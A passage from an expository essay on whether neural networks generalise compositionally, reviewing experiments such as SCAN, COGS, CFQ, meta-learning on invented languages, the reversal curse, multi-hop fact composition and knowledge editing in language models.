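By contrast, the best network got 90.3 per cent right in the same experiment with "turn left". LTURN appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it in varied sequences, whereas it was trained to produce JUMP only on its own. The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. The vector for "run" was close to the vector for "look", with a similarity of 0.73 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), but the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15.

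The network may have failed because nothing in its training showed that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni tested this by adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set. The network got 38.3 per cent of the other "jump" commands right when eight were added, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. It did generalise, but gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would need very little evidence that "jump" falls under it. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but, oddly, not "jump right and turn left".

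Networks also did poorly on longer sequences. Those trained on commands needing up to 22 actions got at most 20.8 per cent right on commands needing 24 to 48. Part of the problem was that they stopped too early, since the best network reached 60.2 per cent when the researchers forced it to produce an answer of the right length.

To test whether these problems also arise outside a toy language, Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate English into French, and included the sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times in the training data. When they tested it on eight other simple sentences containing "daxy", such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly with "tired" in place of "daxy", and "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

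*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. The greatest improvements came from building in more structure. In *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024), Russin, Williams and colleagues describe a system in which a neural network writes explicit symbolic rules. It worked out SCAN's grammar from a few examples and was nearly perfect on the "jump" test, but this doesn't show that a network can find the rules without symbolic help.

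### New words and new structures

SCAN covers only a sliver of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made a test closer to real language, in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For "A cat smiled" the formula is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which means that there is a cat, x₁, and an event of smiling, x₂, and that the cat does the smiling. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs as the subject of a sentence but never as the object, and the test then includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

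Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network from scratch. On new sentences of the familiar kinds, all three got 96 to 99 per cent right. On sentences that combined familiar parts in ways missing from the training examples, the transformer averaged 35 per cent and the recurrent networks 32 and 16 per cent. Results varied a lot between copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

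The averages combine two kinds of test with very different results. The hedgehog sentences require lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known structure where it hasn't appeared before. Structural generalisation requires a new structure. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only grammatical objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase describes the subject. Training sentences also nest clauses at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", while test sentences nest them three to 12 deep. Accuracy on the structural tests was zero or close to it.

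Giving the networks 100 training sentences for each held-back word, instead of one, improved lexical generalisation but not structural generalisation. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. The networks failed even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can follow in sentences like Emma's, so human difficulty with deeper nesting doesn't excuse the failure.

Success on the lexical tests may also mean less than it seems to. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that lexical generalisation in COGS only requires filling in fixed templates. A network that has learned the formula for "The baby liked the cat" needs only to put "hedgehog" where "cat" was. Millière and Buckner report that later transformers became nearly perfect at this but still failed almost completely on new structures. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of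 John and the girl, in which two familiar names swap places, requires only the easier, lexical kind of generalisation, while productivity, the ability to keep building longer and more complex thoughts, requires generalising to new structures.

### Failures that came from the test itself

Some of the failures had little to do with meaning. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly, so a network can be marked wrong even when its formula has the right meaning. The number in x₁, for example, is the position of "cat" in the sentence, counting from zero. Any other number, used consistently, would give a formula with the same meaning.

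Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, replaced the formulas with equivalent ones and removed demands unrelated to interpreting sentences. Even basic networks then began to succeed on tests that had looked impossible. Millière and Buckner trace the trouble to accidental links between a structure and its position. In COGS training sentences, a phrase like "on the plate" always comes after the verb, because it describes only the verb's object. A network can learn that such phrases belong late in a sentence, and no training sentence would contradict this.

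The artefacts explain part of the failure but probably not all of it. Kim and Linzen had already checked whether their networks built the right structure for deeply nested sentences but got the numbers wrong. This accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the errors, while in 90.3 per cent the network had stopped writing too soon. Wu, Manning and Potts designed their revised test to come closer to measuring interpretation, and it is still very hard.

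### More data or more varied data?

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), by Daniel Keysers and colleagues, introduced the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a data set that replaced the single gap with a difference between training and test questions that can vary by degree. A network has to turn each question, such as whether some art director of a film was also someone's parent, into a database query. The questions come from a set of rules, so the researchers know which rules and combinations went into each one. They can divide the questions so that the training and test sets use the same rules about equally often but combine them as differently as possible.

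*Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) reports that standard networks do poorly on these maximally different splits and better on random ones. Between the extremes, accuracy fell steadily as the training and test combinations diverged. Divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11 to 22 per cent. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same pattern holds for networks designed to help with new combinations. Kim and Linzen objected that such a split may not correspond to any principled difference in language. But the statistical measure predicts very well whether a network will succeed, and it matches the gradual improvement that Lake and Baroni found as they added commands with "jump".

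A larger training set tends to contain more combinations, so enough data might solve the problem. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about this. One, by Redhardt, Akram and Schug, is titled *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, while *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, concludes that scaling alone does not lead to it.

Uselis and colleagues trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as an object's colour and shape, but showed them only some of the possible pairs. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two of the training pairs, the networks were nearly perfect on pairs they had seen. On unseen pairs, their accuracy at recognising coloured handwritten digits was about 78 per cent lower. Accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60 to 80 per cent lower when the researchers gave networks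 up to four times as many images of the same pairs.

What helped was variety. When the training set covered less than a tenth of the possible pairs, the networks did no better than guessing on unseen ones. When it covered more than three-quarters, they got over 90 per cent right on most of the data sets. They had also begun to represent an image as a sum of parts, so that the vector for a blue square was roughly a vector for "blue" plus a vector for "square". Such a code makes new combinations easy. If a network has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, then

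blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

because the red and circle parts cancel. Uselis and colleagues proved that with a perfectly additive code of this sort, and enough independent directions to keep the values apart, two pairings for each value are enough for a classifier to get every other pairing right.

The experiment with extra images is weaker evidence against scaling than it sounds. Each value appeared in only one pairing, for instance red only with squares and blue only with circles. A network trained this way can label the shape correctly by looking at the colour, and more red squares would not reveal the mistake. The result shows that more examples of the same combinations can't make up for missing ones. Developers usually scale with data sets that gain new combinations as they grow, and the experiment didn't test that.

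The disagreement with the optimistic paper is also not as deep as the titles suggest. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) list the paper by Redhardt, Akram and Schug among those that require the training set to cover the parts and their combinations sufficiently well. Both sides therefore hold that success depends on coverage, but they differ over how much of it real data supplies. Uselis and colleagues are doubtful, because many ordinary pairings, such as "tiny seat", are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images. They also found that large pretrained vision models did better than chance on unseen pairs but were far from perfect.

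### What would guarantee success

Good coverage makes success likely, but Fodor and his allies wanted to know what would make it certain. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves a condition for this and checks the proof with the proof checker Lean. A small example shows how it works. Let ⊕ stand for the operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and suppose a network has to learn

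y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃

Training covers six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out 100 and 110. An ordinary network could fit those six and give any output for the other two.

Now suppose the designer makes the network first compute an internal value h from x₁ and x₂, and then compute the answer from h and x₃. Suppose also that h can take only two values. The training cases 011 and 101 have the answer 0, while 001 and 111 have the answer 1. To get all four right, the network has to give the pairs 01 and 10 the same h, and the pairs 00 and 11 the other h. It will then treat the unseen input 100 exactly like the training input 010 and correctly answer 1. It will treat 110 like 000 and correctly answer 0. If h could take four values, the network might give the pair 10 its own value, and training would not determine the answer to 100.

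Li's theorem generalises this. A model is guaranteed to handle new combinations if its steps match the steps of the task and each internal value keeps everything the task needs and nothing more. These conditions are also necessary for the guarantee, though networks can succeed without it. The proof of necessity assumes that a guarantee is possible only if training covered every input that each individual step receives at test, or something equivalent.

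Matching the steps is harder for English than for the sum above, where the designer can draw the right two-step network. Somebody would first have to know the right steps for English, and working them out would involve much of the work that symbolic theorists do by hand.

### Combinations that are new only on paper

Suppose a program sorts the letters of a word into alphabetical order and then shifts each letter one place forward, so that a becomes b and z becomes a. Sorting "banana" gives "aaabnn", and shifting that gives "bbbcoo". Shifting first and then sorting also gives "bbbcoo". The order matters only for words containing z, such as "wizard", which becomes "bejsxa" if sorted first and "abejsx" if shifted first.

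A network trained on sort-then-shift may therefore get shift-then-sort right without combining anything. About 79 per cent of random six-letter strings have no z, and for these both orders give the same result, so the network could get that share right by treating the new sequence as the old one. Pruthi and colleagues showed how much this matters by training small transformers on some sequences of simple operations and testing them on others. Some learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write out the result of each step.

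In one version the operations were random one-to-one lookup tables, so no two sequences computed the same function. Transformers that answered directly got none of the new sequences right, even those with only two steps, while transformers that wrote out each step were nearly perfect. In the version with sorting, shifting and four other operations on strings, direct answers were often right. The researchers then varied how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Accuracy was close to zero when none did and roughly 80 per cent when all did.

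Pruthi and colleagues used a loose definition of equivalence, under which two sequences count as related if they agree on as little as 1 per cent of inputs. Test sequences without relatives are therefore very unfamiliar. When they required 95 per cent agreement instead, direct answers to the sequences that counted as new were right 84 per cent of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the networks can generalise because, as the words without a z show, a network can do well on a sequence that partly agrees with a familiar one just by repeating the familiar one.

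They also tested a pretrained language model, Llama 3 8B, on predicting the output of short computer programs. Further training on some programs greatly improved its predictions for other programs that computed the same function in a different way, but helped very little with programs that computed a different function. They don't claim that the shared function is the only reason for the improvement, because real programs differ in too many ways to control. Still, a benchmark that counts a combination as new whenever its exact sequence is missing from the training set is likely to overstate how well models that answer directly handle new combinations.

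Writing out the steps didn't fully solve the problem either. Both kinds of transformer did worse when operations appeared in different positions or next to different neighbours than in training, for instance when an operation came first but had never done so in training.

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) make a different criticism of the older tests in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*. A SCAN command such as "walk left and jump left" already lists the actions in order, so a network only has to interpret it. In their own task, the network is given two six-by-six grids of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows, swap columns or rotate small blocks, and one move can partly undo another.

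Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples. Bigger models did better throughout. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6 per cent of an ordinary held-out test but only 55.3 per cent of a set of puzzles that combined moves in more intricate ways, and 15.8 per cent of the hardest third. Most of the hardest puzzles were longer than anything in training, but the model solved only 54.3 per cent of those with five to eight moves, well within the training range. Its results returned to about the level of the ordinary test when the researchers limited the interactions between moves or gave it all but the last move.

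The experiment shows how easily a simple test can miss a weakness, but that weakness may not be a failure to combine known parts. With 86 different moves available at each step, finding the right eight is a hard search problem, and most people would struggle with it even if they understood every move perfectly.

### Practising on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested a remedy in their SCAN paper. A network trained on many different learning problems with similar kinds of rules might learn to look for the rules. They tested the idea in a 2023 *Nature* paper and called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

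Each problem is a tiny language of invented words, whose meanings are rows of coloured discs. Some words name a colour and others are instructions. A simplified problem might look like this:

| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | blue |
| kiki | yellow |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | blue blue blue |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The answer is three yellow discs, because "blicket" evidently means "three times". As with "jump" in SCAN, the learner has seen "kiki" only by itself. In the main test, the other two instructions were to swap the discs on either side and to surround one colour with another.

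The network is a standard transformer. It receives the examples and the question as one long input, and training adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely. In the next problem, "dax" might be green and "fep" might be an instruction. Training used 100,000 problems in all. Because the meaning of "dax" keeps changing, storing it in the weights would be useless. The network does better if its weights encode a way of working out meanings from the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns each new language only by processing the examples in its input.

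Lake and Baroni gave the same task to people, who had no such training. According to Millière and Buckner, the network matched human accuracy and reproduced typical human mistakes and biases. Lake and Baroni called another version, which they had not fitted to people's answers, "perfectly systematic". GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, got 58 per cent right. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

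### Putting the network through more tests

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the "perfectly systematic" version of Lake and Baroni's network, keeping the example sentences and rules of the main test but asking different questions. They generated 100 random test strings and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

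One difficult string has the form "red surround yellow after yellow three times", where yellow is the colour that the network has been shown only by itself. The correct answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red, which the network gave for 46 per cent of the assignments. Yet it succeeded on the almost identical string "yellow surround yellow after yellow three times".

Its success also depended on which colour was held back from the examples. It was right 62 per cent of the time with green and 16 per cent with yellow. Colour words are arbitrary labels, so a learner that has understood the rules should do equally well with all of them.

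Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule "three times" to other numbers. In the original training, an instruction always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but it failed at nine. It also failed when the rule was to repeat something once, that is, to copy it, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. New networks trained without any rules of length four couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training had included lengths three and five.

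In response to an early version of these findings, Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be to blame. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order, the share of correct answers to the troublesome string rose from 46 to 64 per cent, which means he was partly right. But the order doesn't change the meaning of any word, so they regard the improvement as another sign that the network is fragile.

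Woydt and colleagues found similar problems in a different version of the network. Of the 200 validation languages used to test it, 179 used a set of instructions that had already occurred together in training, though not necessarily with the same invented word for each instruction. The network could therefore have done well by remembering familiar sets and working out which word went with which instruction.

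They also ran each test question ten times. In the three worst languages, the network was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In the worst one, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "three times", but the network often treated "fep" as if it meant "three times". The only example containing "fep" also contained "gazzer", but other examples made the meaning of "gazzer" clear, so a careful reasoner could have worked out the difference. Some of the other errors are more forgivable, because the grammar was sometimes ambiguous about which instruction to apply first.

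Lake and Baroni's result is still substantial after these retests. A standard transformer, with no symbolic parts, can learn to infer the meanings of new words from a handful of examples and often combine them correctly. But it learned to do this for the kinds of rules in its training, and it failed on rules only slightly outside that range. As with SCAN, success depends on what the training set covers, but here the set has to cover kinds of rules instead of kinds of sentences.

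### Is it enough to behave like people?

Defenders of the network can reply that people are unsystematic too, and that a model of the mind should make human mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject this, because even a perfect imitation of human answers would not explain why thought is systematic. They also find the network's imitation unsurprising, because Lake and Baroni trained the human-like version on people's answers to the same kind of task.

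Russin and colleagues split Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma into two questions. They argue that researchers can answer the first, whether networks can be systematic at all, by studying the networks' behaviour. To answer the second, whether a successful network merely implements a symbolic system, researchers have to look inside the network and agree on what counts as a symbolic system.

They draw on an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans. In a language with ten names and ten descriptions, a speaker could understand all 100 sentences either by knowing the parts and how to combine them or by memorising 100 separate meanings. The speaker's behaviour on those sentences would be the same in both cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to teach the speaker a sentence with a new name, such as "Zed is tall", and see whether "Zed is happy" makes sense as well. Only a speaker who knows the parts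 will understand it. The test with "jump" works in the same way.

Evans's argument is a good reason to take behaviour seriously, since classical theorists themselves inferred mental symbols from the way people extend what they know. But the argument supports that inference only if the learner succeeds in all cases. If a network extends "three times" to a new colour when the colour is green, but usually fails when it is yellow, Evans would count that sort of evidence against the network.

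If a training method did produce reliable success, it could help explain why people are systematic. They might be systematic because childhood gives them a lot of practice at combining things, a possibility Lake and Baroni briefly considered. Russin and colleagues think that training a language model on huge amounts of text may give it the same kind of practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas point to GPT-4's score of 58 per cent as evidence against this, though a single score from a 2023 model can't show the limits of the approach.

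The comparison with people is also incomplete. Lake and Baroni gave their participants only a handful of complex strings, and Goodale and Mascarenhas gave their new strings only to the network. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new strings. That seems very likely for strings that require repeating something four or nine times, but it would need testing for strings that have three instructions in a row and more than one possible reading.

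## Can a network use the facts it has learned in every direction?

Besides combining words, another test of structure is what a system can do with a fact it has learned. Explicit knowledge bases set a clear standard. Suppose a knowledge base holds teaches(Ann, Bill) and works_at(Ann, Hillside). A program can use the first entry to find whom Ann teaches or who teaches Bill, and it can join the two entries to find where Bill's teacher works. If Ann changes schools, someone corrects one entry, and later searches use the new school. An entry can also record its source.

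Knowledge graphs such as Wikidata are large semantic networks that work this way. A language model keeps its facts in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Its design does not provide these four operations, so it has them only if training produces them.

### Reading a fact backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 facts the name came first, and in another 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on all of these and then questioned it in both directions. These are the percentages it got right:

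| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When models were trained on sentences that put a name before its description, and then asked a question that gave the description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data made no difference.

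The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders GPT-4's training data stated these facts.

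GPT-4 easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure isn't a misunderstanding of logic. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as this.

### Why the second direction is missing

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches a model to predict "Bob" from "Alice", but not "Alice" from "Bob". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the weight from Alice to Bob grows, but the weight from Bob to Alice ends up the same as the weight from Bob to any other wife. When asked for Bob's wife, the model therefore gives every wife the same score.

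Their remedy is to add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". A stripped-down table of weights, with one row for each input and one column for each output, shows why this might work:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | ? | 1 |

The fact about Alice's husband fills the top right cell, and the two statements of identity fill the diagonal. Training in this network favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of how complicated the table is. The norm is about 2.24 if the missing cell is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training favours the table that links Bob back to Alice.

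In a language model with a billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about 50 per cent. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single tokens but only 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. The version that worked also included sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These nearly state the reversed fact, with "Alice's husband" in place of "Bob". With only plain identity statements, the model never learned to reverse facts.

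Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made models almost equally accurate in the two directions, and attributes the curse to word order rather than to difficulty with the meaning of inverse relations.

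A repaired model may have stored one fact that it can read both ways, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training sentences and had models restore them. On the celebrity facts, a model that reads in both directions got 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions right, and an ordinary left-to-right model got 45.0 per cent. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so that the models never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero. The internal patterns for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. A probe for a consistent step from one to the other did no better than chance when tested against some unrelated or loosely related facts. The probe could have missed a more complicated link, but the results suggest that the models had stored each fact and its reverse separately.

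Widely documented facts probably appear in both orders often enough to hide most of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When GPT-5 had to answer at once, it correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse, among facts it had demonstrably stored. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. For most models, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. So the reversed link is usually stored but harder to retrieve.

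### Joining two facts

Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it can answer each step by itself.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), using tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest, but didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that reason before answering did better, with a gap of 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

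A correct answer doesn't prove that a model joined two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a small Llama model as words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, so the model may have learned a direct association between films and years.

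Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions meant to rule out such associations. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released less than three years after GPT-4, got 60 per cent. On four-step questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. The two newer models each gained about 14 percentage points when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, apparently because this gave them more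 room to compute.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

A transformer processes a question layer by layer. To find where Bill's teacher works, it first has to identify the teacher, Ann, and then look up her school in the remaining layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts to see when this fails. The model learned every fact individually, but practised two-step questions on only some of them. It could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in that practice, but always failed if it had seen the second fact only by itself.

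The lower layers found the person in the middle. But for single facts, the lower layers did the whole lookup and the upper layers only turned the result into a word. The upper layers had never needed to look up the second fact, so it was stored in the lower layers, where the upper layers could not use it. The researchers then ran the question through the same four layers twice, which made each fact available at both steps. The model then succeeded on all the kinds of question it had failed.

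As in Marcus's copying task, sharing weights let the network apply in one place what it had learned in another. But weight sharing didn't give such models a rule they could apply to anything. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to transformers that had shared layers and had already learned to join facts. The models could join a new fact to an old one when the new fact was the first step. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right intermediate person but didn't reach the final answer.

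Larger models have a similar weakness with newly taught facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed if one was a real fact they already knew.

### Checking that the parts are secure

One objection to the compositionality gap is that a model might get a single question right by luck. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore counted a combined question only if the model had given the right answer for every component fact across several phrasings, and had then answered each sub-question correctly by itself. Their 390 questions were about dates, for instance asking a model to put four events in order.

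Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 88 to 90 per cent on the separate facts, but on questions that needed two facts their failure rates were 0, 12 and 47 per cent. Failure rates rose steeply with the number of facts, and each model failed at least 81 per cent of the questions that needed eight. The samples are small, since only 17 to 25 questions per model passed both checks at two facts and as few as 11 at eight. The researchers classified 28 per cent of the failures they examined as errors of scoring or format. The prompt also limited the models to a few sentences of reasoning.

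Practice helped, but with limits similar to those of the networks in the previous section. Yu and colleagues rewarded one model for correct answers to questions with two, four or six facts. Its failure rate on six-fact questions fell from 79 to 28 per cent, but on eight-fact questions, which it had not practised, the rate fell only from 81 to 72 per cent. Adding eight-fact questions to the practice lowered that rate to 36 per cent.

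### Changing one fact

If a person becomes a citizen of Japan, the head of state of their country of citizenship changes too. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts of this kind. The models repeated the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time but got only about 30 per cent of the two-step consequences right. Before this training, they answered only 51 to 54 per cent of the same questions correctly from their original facts, so part of the shortfall was already there.

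In a quarter to a half of the wrong answers, the model repeated the new fact, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. Shi found that the second step reads the person's country from the middle layers, where the internal state still mostly resembled the old country. Ordinary training had changed the model's answer near the output. In one model, replacing the middle-layer state with the model's own pattern for "Japan" roughly doubled the share of consequences the model got right, which supports this account.

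Shi's remedy trains the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person to produce the pattern the model has when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. It also holds the same phrase steady for a few other people. These are the ranges across the three models:

| Percentage correct after the edit | Ordinary training | Shi's method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step consequences | 30 | 62–71 |
| Same kind of fact about others | 26–42 | 46–66 |
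| Unrelated facts | 65–83 | 79–92 |

The lower two rows cover only facts that the model had right before the edit, so they measure damage. Even with the better method, teaching a model one person's new citizenship made it forget at least a third of the facts of that kind that Shi tested. Changing an entry in a knowledge base doesn't alter the other entries, but some of them may then be wrong. A program that has already stored the conclusion attends(Bill, Hillside) has to withdraw it when Ann moves, so it has to record which conclusions rest on which facts.

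A record like that also lets a reader trace an answer to its source, which is hard in a network. Roger Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much adding a given training example would change a model's output. They found that examples with two names in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples with the order reversed, which fits the reversal curse. But the method only estimates influence, through a series of approximations, whereas a knowledge base can store a reference to the source.

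### Facts in the prompt and steps on the page

Defenders of networks reply that nobody has to rely on a model's memory. A developer can put the facts in the prompt, or have a program retrieve them from a store, and then correct a fact by changing the text. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from memory with answers from the prompt in three large open models with reasoning switched off. The questions took two steps, such as finding the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born. Working from memory, the models got 37 to 64 per cent right, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, they got 100 per cent.

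That advantage has limits. The same models solved only 4 to 29 per cent of six-step chains in the prompt. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links, they could name a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Smaller models may fail sooner. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters with prompts that gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. None reliably beat guessing when asked for a year that took two steps to find. Yu and colleagues gave one 7-billion-parameter model all the facts about fictional families, places and numbers. It answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but got the combined question wrong in 32 of those 36.

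Letting a model write out its steps does more to close the gap. When allowed to reason at greater length, an 8-billion-parameter model in the same study corrected 23 of its 32 failures. This fits how the facts are stored, because once the model has written "Bill's teacher is Ann", the name is in the text and the lookup of Ann's school can start from the first layer again. Writing out steps is often good enough for engineering purposes, and most leading models now do it by default. The result is more awkward for connectionists in the older debate, because the model does best when the intermediate result is an explicit symbol that it can read back.

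### What a knowledge base leaves out

The facts compared so far suit a knowledge base. Detkov and colleagues limited their questions to 30 relations between well-known things, each with a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's father. Much of what people know is harder to store this way. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia's prose because facts there are often indirect, with relations that depend on context and don't fit a simple triple of subject, relation and object. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but played(Oasis, Boardwalk) leaves out that the gig was the first. A designer can add a relation for first gigs, but has to foresee the need for it.

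Vague statements such as "Ann is a strict teacher" are harder still, because they have no clear boundary between true and false. A symbolic system can attach a number to such a statement, but someone has to choose the number. A network uses degrees from the start, which also lets it apply a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas, as in Hinton and colleagues' example. A knowledge base with only the chimpanzee entry can't be used to answer a question about gorillas unless someone has written a rule.

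Gaps also weaken backwards search, the operation that knowledge bases do best. A search for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children finds only those whom someone has entered, and an empty result may mean that a person has no children or that nobody recorded them. Calderon and colleagues found that two of the largest networks, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. Without reasoning, though, the models could not reliably produce between a quarter and a third of them when the wording or direction of the question changed.

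## Do language models reason, or do they match patterns?

When a language model has learned two facts but can't combine them, critics often say it was never reasoning. In their view, language models reproduce patterns from their training data, which looks like reasoning only when a problem resembles one that people have already solved.

In the crudest version of this view, the model is a giant lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of every possible exchange for a suitable reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work like this. They do memorise some passages word for word, but they can store only a limited amount, and they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data.

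In the more serious version, critics hold that language models mostly succeed at interpolation and are unreliable at extrapolation. Interpolation means making predictions for cases similar to the training examples, and extrapolation means making predictions where training gives little or no support. If the critics are right, a model should do worse when someone changes the wording or numbers of a familiar problem but not its logic, and when a problem takes more steps than the ones in its training.

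Both predictions depend on what counts as similar. Someone who decides after every success that the problem must have resembled something in the training data can never be proved wrong. For a fair test, researchers have to decide what counts as similar beforehand, for example by training a model on small numbers and testing it on large ones.

### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Faith and Fate*, using problems whose steps can be drawn as a graph. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, a pupil works out 7 × 9 = 63, carries the 6, adds it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, and puts the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Each number is a point in the graph, with arrows leading to it from the numbers used to calculate it. The longest path here has four steps, from the original digits to 63, the carried 6, 34 and then 343. Problems with longer paths, or more results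 to keep track of at once, should be harder.

The other two tasks were logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a problem about lists. In the list problem, the model has to choose the numbers with the highest total without choosing two that are next to each other in the list. For the list 3, 5, 4, the answer is 3 and 4, which add up to 7.

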